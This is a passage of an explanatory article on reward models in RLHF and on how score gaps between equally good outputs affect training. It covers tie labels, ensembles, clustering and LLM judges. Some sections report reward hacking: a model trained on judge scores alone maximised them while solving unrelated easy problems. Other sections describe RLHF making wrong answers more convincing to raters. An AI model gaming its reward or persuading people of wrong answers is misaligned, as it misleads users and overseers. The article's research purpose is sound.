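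There is much less direct evidence for that. The hedging experiment started with equally correct answers but ended with worse ones, and the image training that made pictures darker also ended with worse outputs. The spread of goblins was closer to harmless variation, but that case has no control group. So there is good evidence that a reward can spread a harmless feature, but it is much less clear how often this happens in ordinary training.

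Researchers could use human votes to distinguish the two effects. If optimization only selects among equally good outputs, people should rate outputs from early and late in optimization the same, while some feature becomes steadily more common. If it lowers quality, people should increasingly prefer the earlier outputs. To detect the harm from repetition, researchers would also need to show people many outputs from the same model.

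Among the experiments described here, only Stiennon and colleagues had people rate outputs at a range of optimization levels. LLM judges are a poor substitute for human raters because they may share the reward's biases and often pick a winner where people see a tie. Human ratings would also cost less than it might seem. Detecting a 55–45 preference takes about 780 votes, so comparing ten stages of training with the starting model would take about 7,800, far fewer than the nearly 65,000 human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020.

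## Can a gap that people cannot see still be a real difference in quality?

Two outputs that people find equally good can still differ in quality. The difference may be sub-threshold, meaning too small for one rater to detect, or unseen, meaning that raters lack the knowledge or time to notice even a large one. A scorer that gave such outputs equal scores would lose information about that difference. But if the outputs don't differ in quality, training can exploit a gap between their scores.

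### What many raters know together

A reward model is trained on far more comparisons than any one person makes. Suppose people choose an answer with a worked example over a similar one without it 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.20. A single rater would hardly notice this preference, but if 10,000 training pairs differ in this way, the reward model's estimate of the gap will typically be off by only about 0.02. The model can therefore estimate the average preference more accurately than the raters can, though it can learn their habits just as precisely.

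For the same reason, the rate at which raters agree with each other doesn't limit a model's accuracy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels, but the true limit is probably higher. For example, it would be about 83% if, for every pair, about 83% of experts preferred the same report.

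*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) used votes to measure a small improvement of this kind. The researchers had nine reward models choose among responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices, and collected 12,190 blind votes in Chatbot Arena. The copy trained with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, scored 38 points above the original, so people would be expected to prefer it about 55% of the time. The 95% intervals of the two scores didn't overlap. However, this average might combine many ties with a few prompts on which the improvement was obvious.

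### When only one answer is right

Two answers can also look equally good when only one is correct. To test whether scorers can tell, Frick and colleagues took 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers and sampled 32 responses to each. They also measured how often scorers agreed with human votes on a separate set of Chatbot Arena prompts:

| Scorer | Agrees with votes, hard prompts | Picks the correct answer, MATH | Picks the correct answer, MBPP-Plus (code) | Picks the correct answer, average of five benchmarks |
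|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 67% | 86% | 54% | 68% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 67% | 79% | 68% | 69% |
| Always prefer the longer response | 60% | 50% | 31% | 46% |

Choosing the longer response matched 60% of the votes but picked the correct answer less than half the time. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a method can match votes without recognizing correct answers. These scorers date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. The tests also included pairs in which the error was obvious, so they don't show how well scorers do on pairs that people would call equal.

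Forecasting the results of experiments comes closer to that. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of research ideas from published papers and asked which idea had performed better on benchmarks. On 45 pairs about language models, the majority verdict of five expert researchers was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers was right 64.4% of the time.

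The experts sided with their own majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time, so the experts had little shared sense of which idea was better. The test is small, and the 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%. The full set of 1,585 pairs gives firmer evidence. The trained model was right on 77% of them, while GPT-4.1 without the training was right on about 52%, counting any verdict that changed with the order of the ideas as wrong.

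Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) obtained a similar result with a much smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. After training on leaderboard results, an 8-billion-parameter model picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) had already reported that language models beat experts at this kind of task in another field.

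So a model can detect real differences that experts miss. But the two models that compared research ideas learned from measured outcomes, while an ordinary reward model learns from human votes. If raters can't tell which of two answers is correct, their votes contain little information about which one is. The reward model would have to learn what correct answers look like from easier pairs, or use knowledge of the subject from its earlier training.

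### Why training needs score gaps

There is also a practical argument for fine-grained scores, which is that a model learns little from responses with nearly equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance, meaning the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the starting model is likely to give to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. A reward model could rank every response correctly and still teach very slowly, because each update depends on how far a response's score is from the average.

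They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models, treating ArmoRM's scores as the true quality. One reward model was ArmoRM itself with the gaps compressed and the ranking unchanged:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons of Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on comparisons of other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
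| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed version improved Pythia significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the gain in ArmoRM's score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

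This argument doesn't apply to every use of scores. In best-of-n selection only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. The training algorithm in the experiment also doesn't divide scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. Dividing by it would undo any compression that shrank all the gaps in a group equally.

Viswanathan and colleagues reply that variance between responses of different quality helps training, while variance between equally good responses harms it. The Pythia experiment can't distinguish the two because it counts every gap in ArmoRM's scores as a real difference in quality. But ArmoRM gave very different scores to equally correct answers that named different Wimbledon winners.

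In their model of a reward, one step of quality adds s points and the error is spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. With two levels of quality and a share p of good responses, quality contributes p(1 − p)s² to the variance and error contributes s²/12. Quality therefore accounts for 75% of the variance when half the responses are good, 36% when 95% are good, and none when all are good. This makes high variance least reliable as a sign of real quality differences late in training, when most responses are already good.

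A reward that accurately reflects real differences in quality can still slow training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) simulated training with a reward of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. When the mediocre output started out more likely than the best one, training settled on it first and stalled there. Wrongly lowering its reward to −1 led the model straight to the best output. They found a similar effect when training a language model to meet two requirements at once. If one was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. When the two were about equally hard, both methods tended to work.

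### When pass/fail rewards run out

A program that marks answers right or wrong avoids arbitrary score gaps between correct answers, but the model has nothing to learn from a group in which every response is correct, because all the advantages are zero. With eight responses per group, this happens in 43% of groups for a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, and in 66% for one it solves 95% of the time.

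Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, call this signal exhaustion. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with pass/fail rewards, the share of samples with no learning signal rose from about 40% to 69%. The PAPO method keeps the pass/fail reward but also has an LLM judge score the reasoning in correct answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. With this added score, the share was about 44%.

They then replaced the judge's scores with other numbers to see whether any gap between correct answers would help. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, was:

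| Additional score for correct answers | Best accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge's score for reasoning | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random score from three levels | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Length of the response | 47.0% | 40.5% |

This is the best evidence for Viswanathan and colleagues' position. All three additional scores created differences between correct answers, but only the judge's scores gave a lasting improvement. Random scores were worse than no additional scores, and rewarding length helped at first but later did harm. An early improvement therefore doesn't show that a score gap reflects quality.

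The result also supports fine-grained scoring, because it shows that equally correct answers can differ in ways worth rewarding. People could see these differences when they had a reference solution and the same scoring guide. Three annotators graded 332 correct answers this way, and their majority verdict matched the judge's score on 94.6% of them. Giving every answer the top score would have matched about 72%.

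The judge's scores were useful only when combined with the check for correctness. When Tan and colleagues trained on the judge's scores alone, the scores rose to the maximum while accuracy fell to 2.4%. On some hard problems, the model ended up solving an unrelated easy one instead.

Judges can also run out of training signal. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), all the sampled verdicts favored the same side in 78% of groups. A graded penalty for scores that were too high or too low still provided a training signal in those groups. With further training, the judge's scores became better calibrated, but its accuracy did not keep improving.

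### When people prefer the wrong answer

If people can't see a difference in quality, training on their votes may also favor the worse output. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF had made models better at convincing people without making them better at answering questions about long stories or writing programs.

Researchers who later examined the code found serious problems with the setup. In the story task, the program cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded convincing. When the researchers repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

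They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward. With the newer model but the story cut as before, accuracy was much lower, though it no longer fell during training. Missing information was therefore a large part of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. The researchers repeated only one of the settings and didn't rerun the tests with people.

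Wen et al. replied that such cuts are common in training software and that real raters often lack time to check a long source. That is true of some rating work, but few developers would deliberately hide the source from both models. The study shows what can happen when nobody can check an answer, but it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, provide newer evidence of a milder effect. They measured how well LLM raters could judge whether an answer was correct after reading the model's explanation. Among wrong math answers from Tulu3.1-8B that the raters had accepted without an explanation, reading the explanation led them to reject 72% before the model's preference training and 60% after it, so the wrong answers had become harder to catch. In a check with 19 students, the LLMs agreed with the students only moderately (a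 kappa of about 0.5), and the students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them.

### Telling a real difference from a spurious one

Four kinds of test can help show whether a score gap reflects a real difference. Each suits a different reason for people finding two outputs equally good:

| Test | Kind of equivalence it addresses | Evidence of a real difference |
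|---|---|---|
| Check the answers or measure outcomes | Unseen difference | The higher-scoring output is correct more often |
| Ask experts or give raters help | Unseen difference; split opinion if informed raters still disagree | Informed raters favor the higher-scoring output |
| Collect many votes | Sub-threshold difference; equal value if the votes stay level | A slight but reliable preference for the higher-scoring output |
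| Edit one feature and keep the content | Equal value | The gap stays when a harmless feature changes |

Checking answers for correctness works best on pairs that people called ties but in which only one answer is correct. A scorer that can't detect the difference would score the correct answer higher half the time, and about 190 pairs are enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from chance. This test can't compare two correct answers or two poems.

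Expert judgment covers more kinds of work, but it is slow, and experts also disagree. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts took over an hour on average to make each comparison and agreed with each other 71% of the time. At that pace, the 780 votes needed to detect a 55–45 preference would take more than 780 hours. Experts are therefore better suited to finding large errors that ordinary raters miss than to confirming slight preferences.

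Helping raters catch errors requires giving them information they don't already have. Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting explanations in a different style or adding statements of confidence didn't help. Comparing a math solution with other attempts at the same problem did help, as did checking factual answers against outside sources.

Many votes can establish a slight preference, but they can't show whether people prefer an output for its quality or out of habit. If the votes stay evenly split, researchers still need to ask the same people again to rule out opposing preferences that cancel out.

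Editing the text being judged can help show whether a model responds to quality or to something else, such as prestige or style. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of the losing ideas, and their model's accuracy held up, so its verdicts didn't depend on prestige. RM-Bench tests for style by pairing correct and incorrect answers written more or less elaborately. According to *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges from the Laya family were right on 59% to 62% of pairs when the correct answer was more elaborate, but on only 34% to 41% when it was less elaborate, so their score gaps depended more on style than on content.

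Even a strong judge can be wrong when it is confident. When the JEV judge gave its choice a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong on 1.5% of pairs where the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% of pairs where the better answer was less elaborate. Edits also reveal only the biases that someone thinks to test. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose hundreds more features to check, and found only a slight bias.

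## What stops a score from rewarding differences that do not matter?

Developers can train the reward model to keep meaningless score gaps small, discount those gaps when they update a language model, or let an LLM judge declare a tie. Most of these methods reduce random error but do less to correct a consistent preference for something harmless, such as a closing question.

### Labeling ties in the training data

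When a rater has to choose between two equally good responses, training pushes their scores apart. A tie label has the opposite effect. In the 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, with g as the score gap r(A) − r(B) and θ as the tie parameter,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−g))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) / ((1 + θe^(−g)) · (1 + θe^g))

When θ = 1, ties are impossible and the first line is the ordinary formula. When θ = 2, a score gap of 1 in A's favor gives A a 57.6% chance of winning, B 15.5%, and a tie 26.9%. A tie is most likely when the gap is zero, so each tie label pulls the two scores closer together.

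Liu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, which has over 160,000 pairs. They had no human tie labels, so they used two language models to label pairs whose responses were equally good. Llama 3 70B labeled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5%), and Qwen2 72B labeled 3,553 (about 2%). In the study of ChatGPT histories, people called 18% of pairs ties, so the two models may well have missed most of the ties in HH-RLHF.

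The researchers then trained Pythia-2.8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The version that used tie labels beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose, and it won clearly when every pair was a tie. However, DPO scores a response by how much more probable it is under the current model than under the starting model, so all responses have the same score when training begins, and a model trained only on ties should barely change. The all-ties result therefore suggests only that learning nothing from tied pairs is better than learning from forced choices between them. A developer could also achieve this by dropping the tied pairs.

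Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for existing datasets that lack tie labels. It adjusts nonzero score gaps but leaves gaps of zero unchanged, so it doesn't help with equally good responses.

Ordinal labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better", add information that a bare choice lacks by indicating how far apart two scores should be. Viswanathan and colleagues describe work by Afsharrad and colleagues (2026), who trained reward models on such labels to improve overall accuracy but didn't separately measure how the models treat equally good responses. The weakest labels may be unreliable, since people in the study of ChatGPT histories often changed their slight preferences when asked again.

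### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Paraphrases are a cheap source of responses that ought to score the same. In *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B reword each response in a training set of rated conversations, and then trained a reward model to minimize

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where s is the human rating, y′ is the paraphrase of y, and α is 10. Suppose the rating is 4 and the model gives the original 4.2 and the paraphrase 3.7. The first term is only 0.04, while the second is 2.5, so training mostly works on closing the gap between the two versions.

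The table compares this model with one trained in the usual way, first on the original RewardBench pairs and then on the transformed ones:

| RewardBench prompts | Original pairs, usual → paraphrase training | Transformed pairs, usual → paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
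| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that the loss of accuracy under transformation shrank by about half on the Chat prompts. But 3.1 points of that 7.4-point reduction came from the new model's lower accuracy on the original pairs. On the Safety prompts, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the transformed pairs, possibly because the training conversations included no safety prompts.

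The benefit extended to changes the model had never seen in training, such as typing errors. It was less dependable for paraphrases, even though the model was trained on them. The loss from paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on Chat, but hardly changed on Chat Hard and rose slightly on Reasoning.

Each of the two reward models was used to pick the best of 64 responses and to select responses for further training. Outputs obtained with the new model won up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B judged those comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so it would be worth having people check the results.

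Paraphrase training teaches a model to give the same score to two wordings of one answer. It doesn't teach the model to score different answers equally when both are correct, such as Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah as examples of Wimbledon winners.

### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023 with ensembles of five reward models. Each model's scores include an arbitrary constant, which would have made a median across models meaningless. They therefore added a small training penalty that kept the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

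A larger reward model then compared the summary the ensemble picked from 64 candidates with one from the starting model. It scored the ensemble's pick higher 90% of the time when the five members had different pretraining seeds and 87.3% of the time when they shared one. A single reward model's pick scored higher 85.3% of the time. More cautious ways of combining the members' scores, such as subtracting their standard deviation from their average, made little difference.

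The ensembles failed when their members shared the same errors. In training for helpful dialogue, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies, so there was no sign that raters favored them. Summaries optimized against an ensemble doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the human data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but badly for responses unlike any in the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

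Averaging a reward model's scores over several passes also doesn't create ties between equally good answers. When Viswanathan and colleagues averaged four noisy passes, specificity (the chance that equally good answers get scores within a set tolerance of each other) fell from 42.4% to 42.2% for Skywork V1 and from 41.4% to 32.0% for GRM.

### Giving uncertain scores less weight

Instead of averaging the disagreement away, a developer can use it to decide how much each score should count. Banerjee and colleagues define the risk of an update as the probability that it leaves the model no better than before. For small updates and normally distributed errors, they prove which way of measuring the distance from the starting model minimizes that risk. Their practical method, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), replaces each score with

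(r(x, y) − c(x)) / σ²(x, y)

where σ² is the variance of the response's score across an ensemble, and c(x) is an average for the prompt that gives more weight to scores with low variance. A response 2 points above c(x) with a variance of 4 gets 0.5, while one that is 1 point above with a variance of 0.5 gets 2.

The researchers tested the method with an ensemble of 20 reward models and treated a separate reward model's scores as the truth. With the unmodified scores, Qwen2.5-7B ended up worse than it started in 28% to 64% of cases, depending on how much they let it change. With RAPO, the figure was 5% to 7%. Pythia-1.4B benefited much less. Its figure fell from 38% to 25% at the loosest limit and hardly changed at the tightest ones. An older approach, subtracting a multiple of the variance from the score, barely helped either model.

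RAPO can do harm when a gap is small but consistent. Suppose two responses differ by 0.1 points and each score has a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing by the variance turns the gap into 10, while a gap of 2 points between scores with a standard deviation of 1 stays at 2. The smaller gap now has five times as much influence as the larger one. This is appropriate if the smaller gap reflects quality, but if it comes from a bias that all 20 reward models share, such as scoring lists higher, RAPO strengthens that bias.

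Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), the method from Ono and colleagues, needs only one reward model. It relies on the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would reverse the sign of a response's advantage. If Δ is that change, the method multiplies the advantage by

1 − ε/Δ

When Δ is 4ε, the response keeps three quarters of its advantage. When Δ equals ε, the response has no effect on training. When Δ is below ε, the multiplier is negative, and training pushes the response in the opposite direction. The developer sets ε indirectly by choosing what share of each batch should fall below it, which was 40% in one set of experiments.

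So SignCert-PO acts on near-ties too. A response that scores barely above its group's average usually has a small Δ, and training then makes that response less likely. This might slow the spread of a harmless habit that earns slightly higher scores, though Ono and colleagues didn't test this.

They measured quality with a larger model, by how often it preferred the trained model's output to a human-written reference response. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of six settings:

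| Task and model | Before training | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

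The exception is the second row, where another method reached 78.3%. SignCert-PO's largest gain was with the smallest reward model, and for that model the gain shrank as preference data grew. SignCert-PO adds almost no running time because it uses numbers the reward model has already computed. It still needs a KL penalty, since quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO when the penalty was very weak.

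The test covers only the final layer. If the layers below represent a list as evidence of helpfulness, the advantage of a reply with a list may survive every small change to the final layer. When Ono and colleagues disturbed the whole reward model, responses with a large Δ also tended to keep their sign (a rank correlation of 0.72), but small random disturbances don't remove a learned bias either.

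### Clustering the scores

Viswanathan and colleagues are the only ones here who set out to give equally good responses exactly the same reward. Their method, reward clustering, works on any neural reward model without retraining it:

1. Score each response four more times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal units on each pass. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout, and the spread of the scores gives an estimate of their variance, σ².
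2. For every pair of responses, calculate the probability that their scores are really within Δ points of each other. If the observed gap is m and the standard deviation of the gap's error is s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²), the probability is Φ((Δ − m)/s) − Φ((−Δ − m)/s), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.
3. Group the responses so that every pair within a cluster has a probability above a threshold p*.
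4. Rank the clusters by average score and give each response a whole-number reward according to its cluster's rank.

Clustering can remove gaps between scores, but it can't move an answer that the reward model has ranked wrongly. For the Wimbledon question, Skywork V1 gave three correct names −1.3, −1.7 and −8.2, two more correct names −15.4 and −19.3, and two wrong names −18.8 and −21.9. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, the settings that the researchers used for this model (a Δ of 10 and a p* of 0.8) put the first three names in one cluster and the other four in another. This removes the 6.9-point spread among the top three, but it gives Farah and Juan Sebastián Cabal the same reward as two people who didn't win.

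The second step requires evidence that two responses are equivalent, so greater uncertainty strangely makes it less likely to merge them. If each score had a standard deviation of 6, even two identical scores would have only a 76% probability of lying within 10 points of each other, and the algorithm would not merge the responses. Under ordinary reasoning about measurement error, such scores would be indistinguishable.

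This may seldom matter in practice if dropout produces small variances. Viswanathan and colleagues found that extra dropout passes didn't improve the results, which would make sense if the results depend mostly on Δ. They chose Δ and p* for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts, and Δ ranged from 0.08 to 10. Taken literally, a Bradley-Terry gap of 10 means that raters would choose the higher-scoring response about 22,000 times as often as the other, so that value reflects Skywork's inflated scale more than human perception.

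### What clustering gains and loses

On the Ties questions from RewardBench 2, clustering raised specificity for all four reward models and lowered discriminative ability, the chance of ranking the better of two unequal answers higher. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the share of equal pairs above which clustering improves accuracy over all pairs:

| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability | Break-even share of equal pairs |
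|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 15% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% → 50.4% | 98.1% → 96.0% | 29% |
| GRM | 41.4% → 78.5% | 97.0% → 82.6% | 28% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% → 56.0% | 93.3% → 85.4% | 28% |

Viswanathan and colleagues call the loss of discriminative ability modest, which is fair for the two Skywork models, but GRM's loss is large. GRM scored every correct answer above every wrong one on 83.3% of the questions before clustering and 35.3% after. Clustering would make GRM less accurate overall at the 18% tie rate from the ChatGPT histories, but much more accurate at the 53% rate from the English–German translations.

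The more important test is how a language model performs after training on the clustered rewards. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, using each of the four reward models at two KL penalty strengths. They tested the trained models on instruction following and two sets of math problems, for a total of 24 comparisons. Clustering improved performance by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons, and the researchers report no significant declines. With three runs per condition, chance alone would produce about one such improvement in 24, so the overall benefit is probably real.

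The claim of no declines is weaker. On the MATH problems, with the stronger penalty and Skywork V2, average accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4%. One of the three clustered runs failed by answering the worked examples in the prompt. Some runs with unmodified scores failed the same way, so clustering may not have been the cause. The failed clustered run raised the standard deviation to 28.3 points, so even an 18-point fall was not statistically significant.

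Clustering helped most with the reward models that had reduced accuracy the most. With the weaker KL penalty, it raised Llama's MATH accuracy after training from 39.5% to 45.9% with GRM and from 19.1% to 38.0% with ArmoRM. Both results were still below Llama's accuracy before training. In the experiment with planted hedging, clustering also reduced the hedging but did not eliminate it.

The extra passes increased training time by about 15%, and the researchers acknowledge that coarser rewards could slow learning. All the results come from one language model and one training algorithm. As with an ensemble, the variance estimate may be low even for responses far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues warned in 2023 that Monte Carlo dropout might have this problem.

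### Asking a judge more than once

With an LLM judge, a developer can reduce random error by repeating the question. Yagubyan estimated how many repeats it takes for the majority verdict to match the majority over 50 trials:

| Questions | Trials for a 90% match | Trials for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Those with flip rates below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Those with flip rates of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

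A single trial matched 86.6% of the time. Asking every question 11 times is inefficient, because about half need at most three trials and the rest need far more than 11. Yagubyan suggests running 5 to 10 trials first to find the close comparisons, then 20 to 50 more on those.

A stable majority across repeated verdicts doesn't show that one response is better. If a judge chooses A 60% of the time, the majority of 11 verdicts will favor A 75% of the time, and the majority of 51 will do so 93% of the time. More verdicts make the majority more consistent, whatever caused the judge's slight preference. The vote count is more informative than the winner. With 11 votes, only a split of 10 to 1 or 11 to 0 differs significantly from a coin toss, so a developer could record any closer split as a tie.

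Repeating one prompt also misses errors that depend on the prompt. When Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges' majorities agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions. It is therefore better to spread a fixed number of trials over several wordings and judges.

Judging each pair of responses in both orders deals with position bias but doubles the number of judgments. Eisenstein and colleagues collected eight verdicts in each order and took the majority. If the two orders produce opposite majorities, the judge's preference depends on position, and the pair is better recorded as a tie.

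Giving the judge a tie option is not enough. GPT-4.1 had the option in the Search Arena study but called a tie on only about 9% of the pairs that people had judged to be ties. Yagubyan's judges could also call ties, and on three questions GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie while GPT-4o-mini picked a winner. Judges evidently differ in what they count as a tie, so a developer needs to define it in the prompt and check the judge's ties against human ones.

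### Widening the gaps or closing them

Clustering is based on the idea that close scores should become equal. *Pref-GRPO*, the image-training method from Wang and colleagues, does the reverse and spreads them out. It compares every pair of images in a group and rewards each image with its win rate:

w(i) = number of images that i beats / (G − 1)

where G is the size of the group. With eight images and a consistent ranking, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however similar the images are. Wang and colleagues count this wider spread as an advantage, though GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. Win rates do prevent one extreme score from dominating a group, and a direct comparison may be more accurate than two separate scores.

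The reported gains are large. On a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, the generator scored 69.5 after training with win rates, compared with 63.6 after training with UnifiedReward's scores. On prompts that need logical reasoning, it scored 44.1, compared with 32.1. However, the win rates came from a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, so some of the improvement, particularly in reasoning, may be due to a better scorer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, not people, evaluated the images. The method also needs 28 comparisons for each group of eight images, instead of eight scores.

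Clustering has shown smaller and less consistent gains, but programs checked the results, so the measured gains don't depend on another model's scores. But a right-or-wrong test can't show whether clustering erased finer differences that readers would have valued. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same task.

Clustering scores loses information when outputs differ in quality but score closely, while win rates show differences even when outputs are equally good, because the formula has no term for a tie. Random verdicts largely cancel over many prompts, but a consistent preference doesn't. If four of eight equally good replies end with a question and the comparison model always prefers those four, they will win 79% of their comparisons on average and the others 21%. Training will then push as hard toward closing questions as it would toward a real improvement.

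Counting a tie as half a win for each side would remove much of the conflict. If the comparison model rated all eight replies equal, each would have a win rate of 50%, and the group would have no effect on training. This works only if the model can identify ties, which GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mostly failed to do. Until judges get better at this, win rates suit groups whose outputs usually differ in quality, while clustering suits groups whose outputs are often equally good. A developer can find out which kind is more common by having people compare a few hundred pairs of outputs from the model being trained, with ties allowed. It helps to repeat the check late in training, when equally good outputs are likely to be more frequent.
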